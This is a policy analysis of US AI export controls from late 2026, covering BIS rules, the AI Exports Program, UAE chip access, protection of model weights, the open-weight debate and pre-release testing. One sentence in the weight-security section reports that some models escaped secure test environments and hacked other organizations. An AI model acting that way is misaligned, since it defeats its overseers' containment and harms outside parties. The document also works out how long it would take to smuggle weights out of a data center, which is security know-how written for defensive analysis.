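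The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. The rule gives supporters of tighter controls much of what they wanted, but a later administration can withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the Diffusion Rule. A statute would last longer and remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority over existing data centers.

BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, and companies must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up capacity the main subjects for comment. Operators need to know whether BIS will count the maximum number of chips that covered customers can use at once or the average over a month. These figures can differ widely at a data center that rents by the hour. Operators also need to know how to count capacity that several customers share, and whether passing the threshold for a single day breaks the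 rule.

BIS can answer these questions in a final rule, in published guidance or through individual licenses, and it has no deadline for doing so. Existing data centers must have their licenses 29 days after the comment period closes. Most will have to decide whether to keep their Chinese customers before they know how BIS intends to count those customers.

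## Exporting American AI to partner countries under security conditions

On November 16, 2026, the day BIS filed its rule on rented computing power, another part of the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies whose AI products American officials will promote abroad. The administration wants foreign governments and businesses to run their AI on American chips, cloud services and models. To keep the technology from China, it sets conditions on particular buyers instead of using the Diffusion Rule's caps on whole countries.

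### The case for supplying partners

Trump's order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), calls for American AI technologies, standards and governance models to be "adopted worldwide". The theory is that a foreign ministry or bank that builds its services on American software will find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier, and will keep needing new chips and updates that Washington can threaten to withhold. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* describes Huawei and other Chinese companies as expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

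The theory works only where the buyer has a Chinese alternative. It was doubtful that buyers of AI chips had one in 2026, because Chinese prices suggest that Huawei could sell its entire output in China and had little to spare for foreign data centers. Chinese developers can export open-weight models much more easily, since another copy costs them nothing. American suppliers may therefore face their strongest Chinese competition in models and applications, whereas the proliferation risk comes mainly from the hardware.

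Security conditions can be tailored to each buyer, while a national cap applies equally to chips bought by a hospital and chips bought by a front company. But officials have to monitor compliance for years and be willing to punish a partner government, or a company it favors, for violations.

### The American AI Exports Program

The July 2025 order directed Commerce to set up the program, which the department now calls the American SI Exports Program. It offers "full-stack" packages, meaning everything a buyer needs to use AI. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* lists five layers: specialized hardware, systems for handling and labeling data, models, security measures, and applications for particular industries. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) gives health care, education, agriculture and transportation as examples.

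Few companies make all five layers, so companies apply as a consortium led by an "anchor" company. A "pre-set" consortium offers a complete package on an ongoing basis. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the program excludes Chinese companies and technologies. Read literally, that would exclude an American application built on a Chinese open-weight model, though Commerce could enforce this only if it knew which model the developer used.

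The Commerce Secretary chooses the packages after consulting the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025). Companies submitted 78 applications by the June 30, 2026 deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November, Commerce picked 33 consortia with 19 different anchors, as some companies lead several consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* lists Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among them. Salesforce is also in the chosen group, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

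Being chosen does not give any of these companies an export contract. American trade officials will present the packages to foreign buyers, and BIS will prioritize their license applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce also promises "priority access to federal financing" on the program's website. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes this more modestly as referrals to federal lenders. Those lenders can still refuse a loan. One possible source of financing is ExportAI, which the Export-Import Bank started in May 2026.

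Priority review moves an application up the queue without changing the standard for approving it. But the Commerce Secretary both picks the packages and oversees BIS, which licenses the chips in them. A department that has spent months promoting a package to a foreign government will find it awkward to deny the license.

On November 30, Commerce was due to open a second route for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form around a specific deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, so a sale of servers alone could presumably qualify. This is convenient for exporters, but it weakens the argument for the program, because a buyer who takes only American chips can run Chinese models on them.

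*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft and not simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The list of anchors gives this worry some support, since it includes Microsoft and IBM, which sold to foreign governments long before the program existed. To answer the objection, the administration would need to identify buyers who were likely to choose a Chinese supplier and changed their minds because of federal help. Counting packages, or even sales, would not show this.

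### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the best-documented test of using security conditions instead of caps to control chip exports. American officials had long feared that Chinese companies would obtain chips through the Gulf, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had worked with Huawei. In 2024, G42 agreed to use American instead of Chinese technology as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

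The same article describes the Biden administration's conditions for data centers that wanted chips without a separate license for each order. Applicants had to disclose their current and potential customers, explain their cybersecurity, file reports and accept inspections by American officials. BIS would also limit how many chips each data center could receive.

The Trump administration agreed on a technology framework with the UAE in May 2025. BIS carried out part of it on July 10, 2026, through the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close allies. That move alone would have ended the license requirement for advanced chips, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted a list of recipients. Some of these recipients can also receive other sensitive goods, such as thermal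 cameras, under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Other goods under STA | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | No license | No | Approval expires April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | No expiry date |
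| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | License, with favorable review | No | Covers semiconductors and servers |
| Other companies | License, unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS approves | Case by case |

The list shows who can operate large data centers in the UAE without seeking BIS approval for each shipment. The final recipient of the chips and every end user must be on it. BIS defines an end user as someone who receives and ultimately uses the exported item, which does not obviously include a remote customer. G42 could therefore apparently rent its chips to companies not on the list. It would still have to follow the limits on renting to Chinese companies, because its approval does not override the end-use controls.

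BIS's rule sets no maximum number of chips, no inspection schedule and no reporting duty specific to the approved companies. The published list leaves the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) mentions the UAE's commitments to protect American technology as one of BIS's reasons for the upgrade, but BIS did not publish those commitments. The framework or private agreements may contain stricter terms, but the public text sets weaker conditions than those of 2024 and does not replace the Diffusion Rule's basic quota of about 50,000 H100s.

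BIS also cited Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at over $1 trillion, but did not make any approval depend on a particular sum. It promised that the exports would not compromise the building of American data centers. Companies that ship to the UAE do not have to certify this, though BIS requires such a certification from companies that sell H200s to China.

The clearest condition is the deadline for G42 and Core42. In the rule's introduction, BIS explains that the two must become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply for a new approval. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) counts this period as 270 days. BIS does not define "U.S. companies," so a new headquarters in Texas might be enough even if the same Emirati owners kept control. Under the binding text in the Federal Register, however, the approval expires on that date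 unless BIS gives notice, whether or not the two have become U.S. companies.

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Pentagon, which reviews ordinary license applications, has no assigned role. BIS will consider an applicant's compliance record, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined" and predicts that some private Emirati companies will gain little in the near term.

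### What the November rule changed in the Gulf

In November, BIS kept the UAE's special treatment while tightening its rules elsewhere. Holland & Knight describes a license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. For some American companies, this is stricter than the rule for Malaysia and Singapore, where any company with an American parent can receive chips without the new destination license. In the UAE, only companies that BIS has approved can receive them without a license. The July list included OpenAI and xAI, for example, but not Anthropic. G42, however, has an exemption until April that Malaysian and Singaporean operators cannot get under the new country rule.

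Suppliers that use the exception in Southeast Asia and Brazil must file monthly reports that name the parties to each transaction and give the quantity and total processing performance (TPP) of the chips, according to National Law Review. The UAE exception does not appear to require these reports. BIS also abolished the validated program for data centers, whose 2024 version had published inspection and reporting terms. BIS may still impose similar duties privately, but they would no longer appear in the regulations.

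Neither the July rule nor the November rule gave Saudi Arabia a comparable list. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, and BIS still requires a license to export advanced chips there. BIS can therefore review a Saudi order before it ships, limit the number of chips and write security or investment terms into the license. This gives it more control over each Saudi sale than over a sale to an approved buyer in Abu Dhabi. But license information is generally confidential under ECRA, so the public learns the numbers and terms only if the companies, the governments or Congress disclose them.

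### What the United States gains and risks

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the region's governments can afford large data centers whatever Washington decides, and that the United States is better off if American companies supply and run them. An American operator can close a customer's account, and its executives are subject to American courts. G42's turn away from Huawei is good evidence that access to American technology gives the United States leverage. However, G42 made that bargain when its suppliers still needed licenses for advanced chips, so the episode supports offering access on conditions more than it supports removing the license requirement afterwards.

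The sales also bring revenue to American chipmakers and cloud companies, but while chips are scarce, part of that revenue may replace sales to American customers. The more durable benefit would be an American presence in the partner country, with local engineers trained on American systems and a government that consults Washington before it changes supplier.

Against this, the deals can place enough computing power for frontier training outside American territory. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, a data center that draws 100 megawatts could hold:

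100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 H100s

At 40 percent of their peak speed, these chips could perform the estimated computation used to train GPT-4 in about nine days, or complete a training run ten times as large in under three months. A site of this size would exceed the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a whole country.

The host government controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. If relations broke down, the EAR would still apply to the chips, but American agents could not enter the data center without permission. Washington could stop new deliveries and software support, but the chips already there might run for years. BIS justified the UAE's upgrade partly by citing the country's help against Iran, and that cooperation may not last. A data center in Virginia avoids this risk, even when an Emirati investor owns it.

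BIS has not published the full terms of its understanding with the UAE, so neither side of the debate can prove how serious the danger is. It is reasonable to keep guard rotations and network designs confidential. It is harder to defend withholding a cap on chips, the frequency of inspections or the penalty for a violation, because publishing these would not help a thief much and would let Congress judge the agreement.

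### Checking whether the conditions hold

The approved Emirati recipients are listed in Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR, so anyone can track changes. The first date to check is April 6, 2027. If G42 and Core42 are still listed after that, readers can check whether the companies have changed where they are headquartered, who owns them or who appoints their directors. An extension without any such change would suggest that BIS did not treat the deadline as a serious condition.

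Chip numbers are harder to find. The H200 licenses for China showed that announced, approved and delivered chips need to be counted separately. The House Foreign Affairs Committee could publish license records for Saudi Arabia, as it did for China. License records would not include shipments to approved buyers in the UAE, who don't need a license. US customs filings would also not include some of these shipments, because servers can go directly from an Asian factory to Abu Dhabi.

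Inspectors can independently check how many chips an operator has declared by using satellite images and grid connections to estimate roughly how much power the site can use. The calculation above converts that estimate into a maximum number of chips. If that maximum is far above the declared number, inspectors have a reason to visit, although the operator may only have built for future growth. A site with plausible power use could still be serving forbidden customers, so inspectors also need its rental records.

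Signed contracts and losing bids are the evidence to look for in judging the export program. If Chinese suppliers competed for few of the deals, the program is mostly helping American companies make sales they would have made anyway. Where a buyer did choose between American and Chinese suppliers, it matters whether the buyer is running American models a few years later or only American chips.

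## Protecting model weights

An American company that serves its models from a data center in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there, and conditions on the chips do little to protect that copy. Weights are the most complete form in which a model can spread because they contain everything it learned in training. *Understanding New Export Controls on Advanced Computer Components and AI Model Weights* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) cites lawyers at Sidley, who explain that a model produces meaningless output without its weights.

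Copying them takes little time. Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, but suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry it in:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

That is about 13 minutes, and the file would fit on a portable drive. The thief needs far less hardware to run the model than the developer used to train it. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and could barely hold the model, and a second server would leave room for users' requests.

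Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or make its holder keep the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about openly released weights. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability in the model, it can block requests that exploit that ability on its own service, but not on someone else's server.

### ECCN 4E091

BIS has written only one general export control on weights, ECCN 4E091, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) calls it the first American export control on AI models. The control covered closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. About 32,500 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need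 90 days to reach it.

According to Perkins Coie, BIS chose training computation because it considered this measure a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Developers can also calculate it before training ends, while testing a model's abilities requires a working model. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a fixed limit lets through stronger models each year. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no model had yet reached the limit, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

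Exporters needed a license to send model weights to any country, and BIS would presumptively deny applications for countries outside a group of close allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, which could export weights without a license to any country not under an arms embargo. An American developer could therefore have kept a copy of its weights in its own data center in India.

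The control also applied to models that foreigners trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. Simpson Thacher gives the example of a Chinese company that needs an American license to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would rarely have learned of such a transfer, and could have punished it only if the companies depended on American goods or did business abroad.

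Open-weight models were exempt, like other published software, and BIS also exempted some closed models. National Law Review explains that 4E091 did not apply to any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model, so the threshold would rise as more advanced open-weight models were published. If a company anywhere in the world had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would have become exempt.

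Licensing a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. However, the rule compared models by training computation rather than ability. If a developer had used more computation to train a worse model and released its weights for download, that release would have exempted better closed models trained with less computation from the license requirement.

A closed model built on an open one also stayed exempt if the extra training was small, but lawyers disagreed about the limit. National Law Review gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of those used for the most advanced open model, whichever was higher, while Mondaq gives 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent.

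### From non-enforcement to removal

BIS's May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also covered 4E091, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its regulatory agenda, the government had promised "a more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI securely. On November 19, 2026, BIS deleted 4E091, along with the rule on foreign-trained models and the exception for allied companies, as Holland & Knight reports.

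Few models would have fallen under the control when BIS wrote it, but more would have by the time BIS removed it. By 2026 developers had trained models with more than ten times the computation of GPT-4, or over 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Some of these would have needed a license, unless an open model had raised the threshold above their training computation.

### What still restricts the export of weights

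Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR as software or technology, but they no longer have their own classification. Unless another classification applies, a company can send them to most countries without a license. It still needs a license to send them to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, to many parties on the Entity List, or for prohibited uses such as nuclear weapons or military intelligence. An American developer could apparently sell a copy of its model without a license to a civilian company in Shanghai that is not on the Entity List, although it would have strong commercial reasons not to.

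BIS can still stop a particular export with an is-informed letter. Commerce used this tool on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chip licenses can also restrict weights, as the January 2026 rule does for models that Chinese buyers train on H200s. But a general control sets out every developer's duties in advance, whereas a letter works only if officials know about a model and act before it is exported.

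Export law does little to deter a thief, who is already committing a crime. The Economic Espionage Act provides up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors used it against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. He took designs, not weights, but an employee with the right access could copy weights the same way, and convicting that employee would not recover them.

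### The RAND security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, provides the usual scale for judging a developer's defenses. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to planting flaws in equipment before delivery, and defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker each level should probably stop.

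| Level | Meant to withstand | Attacker's assumed resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
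| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 matters most for proliferation. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a government that wants one could reasonably spend far more than $10 million to steal it. According to the RAND report, no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and getting there would require help from national security agencies.

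Their recommendations include keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can access them, and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it. Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabit per second, the terabyte file above would take 93 days to transfer, which gives guards time to notice.

A data center that serves users can't set the limit that low. At four bytes per token, a site producing a million tokens per second sends out about 32 megabits of text per second. A thief who hid the weights in a tenth of that traffic would need about a month to get them out. Strong isolation is therefore easier for a stored copy than for one that customers are using.

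### What developers report

No public authority certifies these levels, so outsiders mostly depend on what the companies report. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard it calls ASL-3, with more than 100 controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for sensitive access. It was aimed mainly at capable non-state attackers. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers from the threats it claimed to stop. The standard is therefore close to SL3 but does not fully meet it, because SL3 covers insiders.

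xAI claimed in 2025 that its security was good enough to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its safety framework that year. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. That is a plan for future models and does not show which level Google has reached.

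None of these statements claims protection against a determined state. Disclosures in 2026 also give reason to doubt how well developers isolate their systems. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that some of their models had escaped secure test environments and hacked other organizations. The disclosures did not concern stolen weights, and weights may be better protected than test environments. But a human intruder might also use an outgoing connection that a company failed to block for its own model.

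### NSPM-11

Trump's main measure against theft is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on June 5, 2026. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. NSA does this through its AI Security Center.

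Trump listed measures that the partnerships "may" include. Developers would learn from threat intelligence which foreign groups are targeting them and how those groups break in. In joint red-team exercises, experts would attack a system to find its weaknesses. The government could help vet staff to guard against insider threats, since it may have information that an employer can't lawfully collect. Agencies could also strengthen the physical and digital security of data centers, do research that companies can't do alone, and give technical support similar to what defense contractors receive.

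These measures make sense for moving from SL3 toward SL4, where a company needs to know how state hackers work. But NSPM-11 sets no security level, requires no reports of attempted theft and does not mention weights by name. A developer already has a commercial reason to protect its weights from competitors, but it would bear only part of the harm if a foreign army used them. Its incentive to pay for SL5 is therefore weaker than the national interest in SL5.

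The same memorandum calls for baseline AI security practices, also within 120 days, but for the "national security enterprise", meaning government agencies. The memorandum could even increase the number of copies of model weights that need guarding. Trump told agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers, to make sure no company could switch off a system that soldiers depend on, and to set up exchanges for sharing models across secure networks. Each of these is easier if the government holds the weights itself. Classified networks are well defended, but every extra site adds staff and equipment that could be compromised.

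Little is publicly known about what the agencies have done since. In late August NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking with developers and wanted "access to all the models", according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The talks were mainly about the voluntary testing program, and he did not name any company. Neither the White House nor NSA appears to have announced a finished security partnership by early December. They may have reasons to keep one secret, since foreign hackers would learn from an announcement which companies had just improved their defenses. Congress could still ask, in a closed hearing, how many developers have joined and which security level each has reached.

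### Why the administration supports open weights

The administration encourages developers to publish their model weights, although doing so gives up the protection that NSPM-11 is meant to provide. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that startups can build on an open model without depending on one supplier, that businesses and agencies can run it on their own machines when their data is too sensitive to send to a vendor, and that researchers need to look inside models to study them. It also said open models could become global standards in some fields, which gave them "geostrategic value". The plan left the decision to publish with the developer and proposed cheaper access to computing power for startups and academics.

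Chinese companies lead the market for open-weight models, and the administration worries that foreign and American firms will come to depend on them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarizes a House report that used data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American business, since large companies often buy directly from a developer. On the other hand, the data omit companies that run open-weight models on their own servers.

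Low prices explain much of the demand for Chinese models. The House report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, partly because firms can adapt open models to their own data. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks and thinks the greater danger is that American developers will fail to compete.

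### Whether release gives away too much

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only if applied at the right points before publication. Publication also bypasses the other controls on access to a model. An Iranian agency could download the weights without smuggling chips, renting a data center or opening an account, though it would still need chips to run the model.

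Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that sufficiently capable open models could help users turn public information into biological weapons. He wants mandatory government safety reviews of open and closed models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues against banning open models but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else.

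The main reply, which Just Security published in August, is that most governments, universities and startups cannot afford to train a frontier model, so they will build on an open one. If American developers stop releasing open models, these users will choose Chinese ones, and the restriction will not have slowed China. An American law also could not remove Chinese models from servers around the world.

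This reply is persuasive for an American model that is no more capable than the best Chinese open model. Releasing such a model adds little to what a hostile group can already download, and it may win users. The reply fails for a model well ahead of anything published, because releasing that model would spread a new capability. ECCN 4E091 set its threshold at roughly this point, although it defined the threshold by computation and did not restrict publication.

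But an American open model may have to be better than the Chinese ones to replace them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* acknowledges that only a narrow range of models is strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish. It proposes that developers release open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. A regular schedule could attract users without a large lead in capability, because businesses want to know that a successor is coming. American developers could also compete on price or trust, which would not give foreign militaries new capabilities.

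### Where the administration and developers stand

On August 4, 2026, officials told developers that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's voluntary safety tests, according to CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*. The exemption covers American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron as well as Chinese ones. The government therefore plans no tests for the models that most need testing before release, since developers cannot correct them afterwards. The exemption matters less while open models are less capable than the closed ones the program was designed for. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials might still review open models that make a leap in capability.

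The administration has been less consistent about Chinese models. In July, after officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, Uren expected it to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). By November it had taken no such action against Chinese model developers. Instead, it was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to go further and bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models.

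Support for American open models has consisted mostly of statements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the country needed more of them (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A White House official said on November 24 that "strong support" for open weights was long-standing policy. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Trump and Vice President Vance had intervened in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Jensen Huang partly because they saw him as the protector of American open models. Garbarino and Moolenaar have asked the administration to give developers of American open models more computing power.

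American companies are divided over open models, largely according to what they sell. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a letter urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Open models give Nvidia many more chip buyers than a few closed developers would. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined to sign.

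OpenAI has released some open-weight models but concentrates on closed ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because, in his view, they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, open models would slow American frontier development as well as spread its results. Investment in closed models was heavy during 2026 even as cheap Chinese models gained users, which suggests that any such effect has so far been small.

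## Testing models before release and choosing who gets them first

A developer that hosts its model, instead of publishing the weights, can test what the model can do and then decide who gets an account. Testing before release helps control proliferation because officials learn what a foreign user would gain while access can still be limited. They can ask the developer for stronger safeguards or a smaller group of first customers. Banks and utilities can use the delay before wider release to fix flaws the model finds in their software.

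### What a test can measure

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows roughly what a foreign customer could do with an account, while testing it with them off shows what someone could do with stolen weights or what a customer could do after bypassing the safeguards. Developers frequently give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Officials need both results because a model that is safe to sell can still be dangerous if its weights are stolen.

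A test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds none. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of network in 1 percent of its attempts. The chance that testers see at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a model has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 26 percent in 30 attempts, 63 percent in 100 and 95 percent in 300. Testers with a few weeks may manage only a few dozen attempts at a long intrusion, while a foreign intelligence service can make thousands. Attackers may also connect the model to better tools than the testers had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

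### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The government's civilian testing center began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements let the institute test the companies' major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

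In early 2025 the institute's survival was in doubt. It had no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris and narrowly escaped large cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The official statement, as reported in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), criticized censorship and regulation, but the center kept its job of evaluating what AI systems can do. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name.

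By May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not released. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to match the AI Action Plan. The new terms allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

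Since the center became CAISSI in autumn 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* has listed the center's tasks as leading unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, assessing foreign models and writing voluntary guidelines. The center is also supposed to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. It therefore tests models from the same companies it represents abroad, and it needs their consent because it cannot demand a model. This gives it good access to developers but puts it in a weak position to tell one to delay a release.

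### The order of June 2, 2026

Trump turned to the intelligence agencies for the most sensitive question, whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Section 3 of his June 2 order gave Treasury, NSA and CISA until August 1 to set up a multi-step process for assessing this.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define such models by size, training computation or any particular skill. Before designating a model, NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) concludes that developers have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

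Next, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against insiders. In the White House text, this period comes before the planned release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. A developer that follows every step gives access to the government first, then the partners, then the public. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the total delay could be well over a month.

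The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the tools that CISA helps hospitals, banks and utilities obtain can include covered models. Anthropic had already done something similar on its own in April, when it gave Mythos to selected companies to strengthen their defenses, and on the day of the order it said it had added another 150 organizations (Fortune, 2026). For proliferation, the choice of partners matters at least as much as the test because it determines whether any foreign company is among the first users, and the order does not specify the partners' nationality.

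Trump also stated that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That statement applies only to section 3. Agencies can still use their powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Ten days later, for example, Commerce relied on export-control law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models.

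The Congressional Research Service warns that the testing could attract attackers by concentrating details about models and cyber threats in federal systems. It also notes that Trump provided no new money for this work, although a classified benchmark requires skilled staff who could earn far more at the companies they are testing.

### What changed before Trump signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that prominent technology executives had also objected. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Administration officials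 had reportedly been arguing for months before the cancellation. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes a dispute between officials worried about cyberattacks and others worried about the effect on industry.

BGR and SiliconANGLE both call the signed order a scaled-back version of the May draft. According to SiliconANGLE, which cites Politico, Trump called on developers in the draft to make covered frontier models available to the government. In the signed order, he instead directs agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" provide access.

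It is unclear how much he cut. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. That draft may already have included the cuts, or the cuts may have affected only a few words. Even a few words could matter a great deal, for example by shortening the review period or replacing "shall" with "may". The evidence fits a late retreat on the terms of access better than a rewrite of the whole plan.

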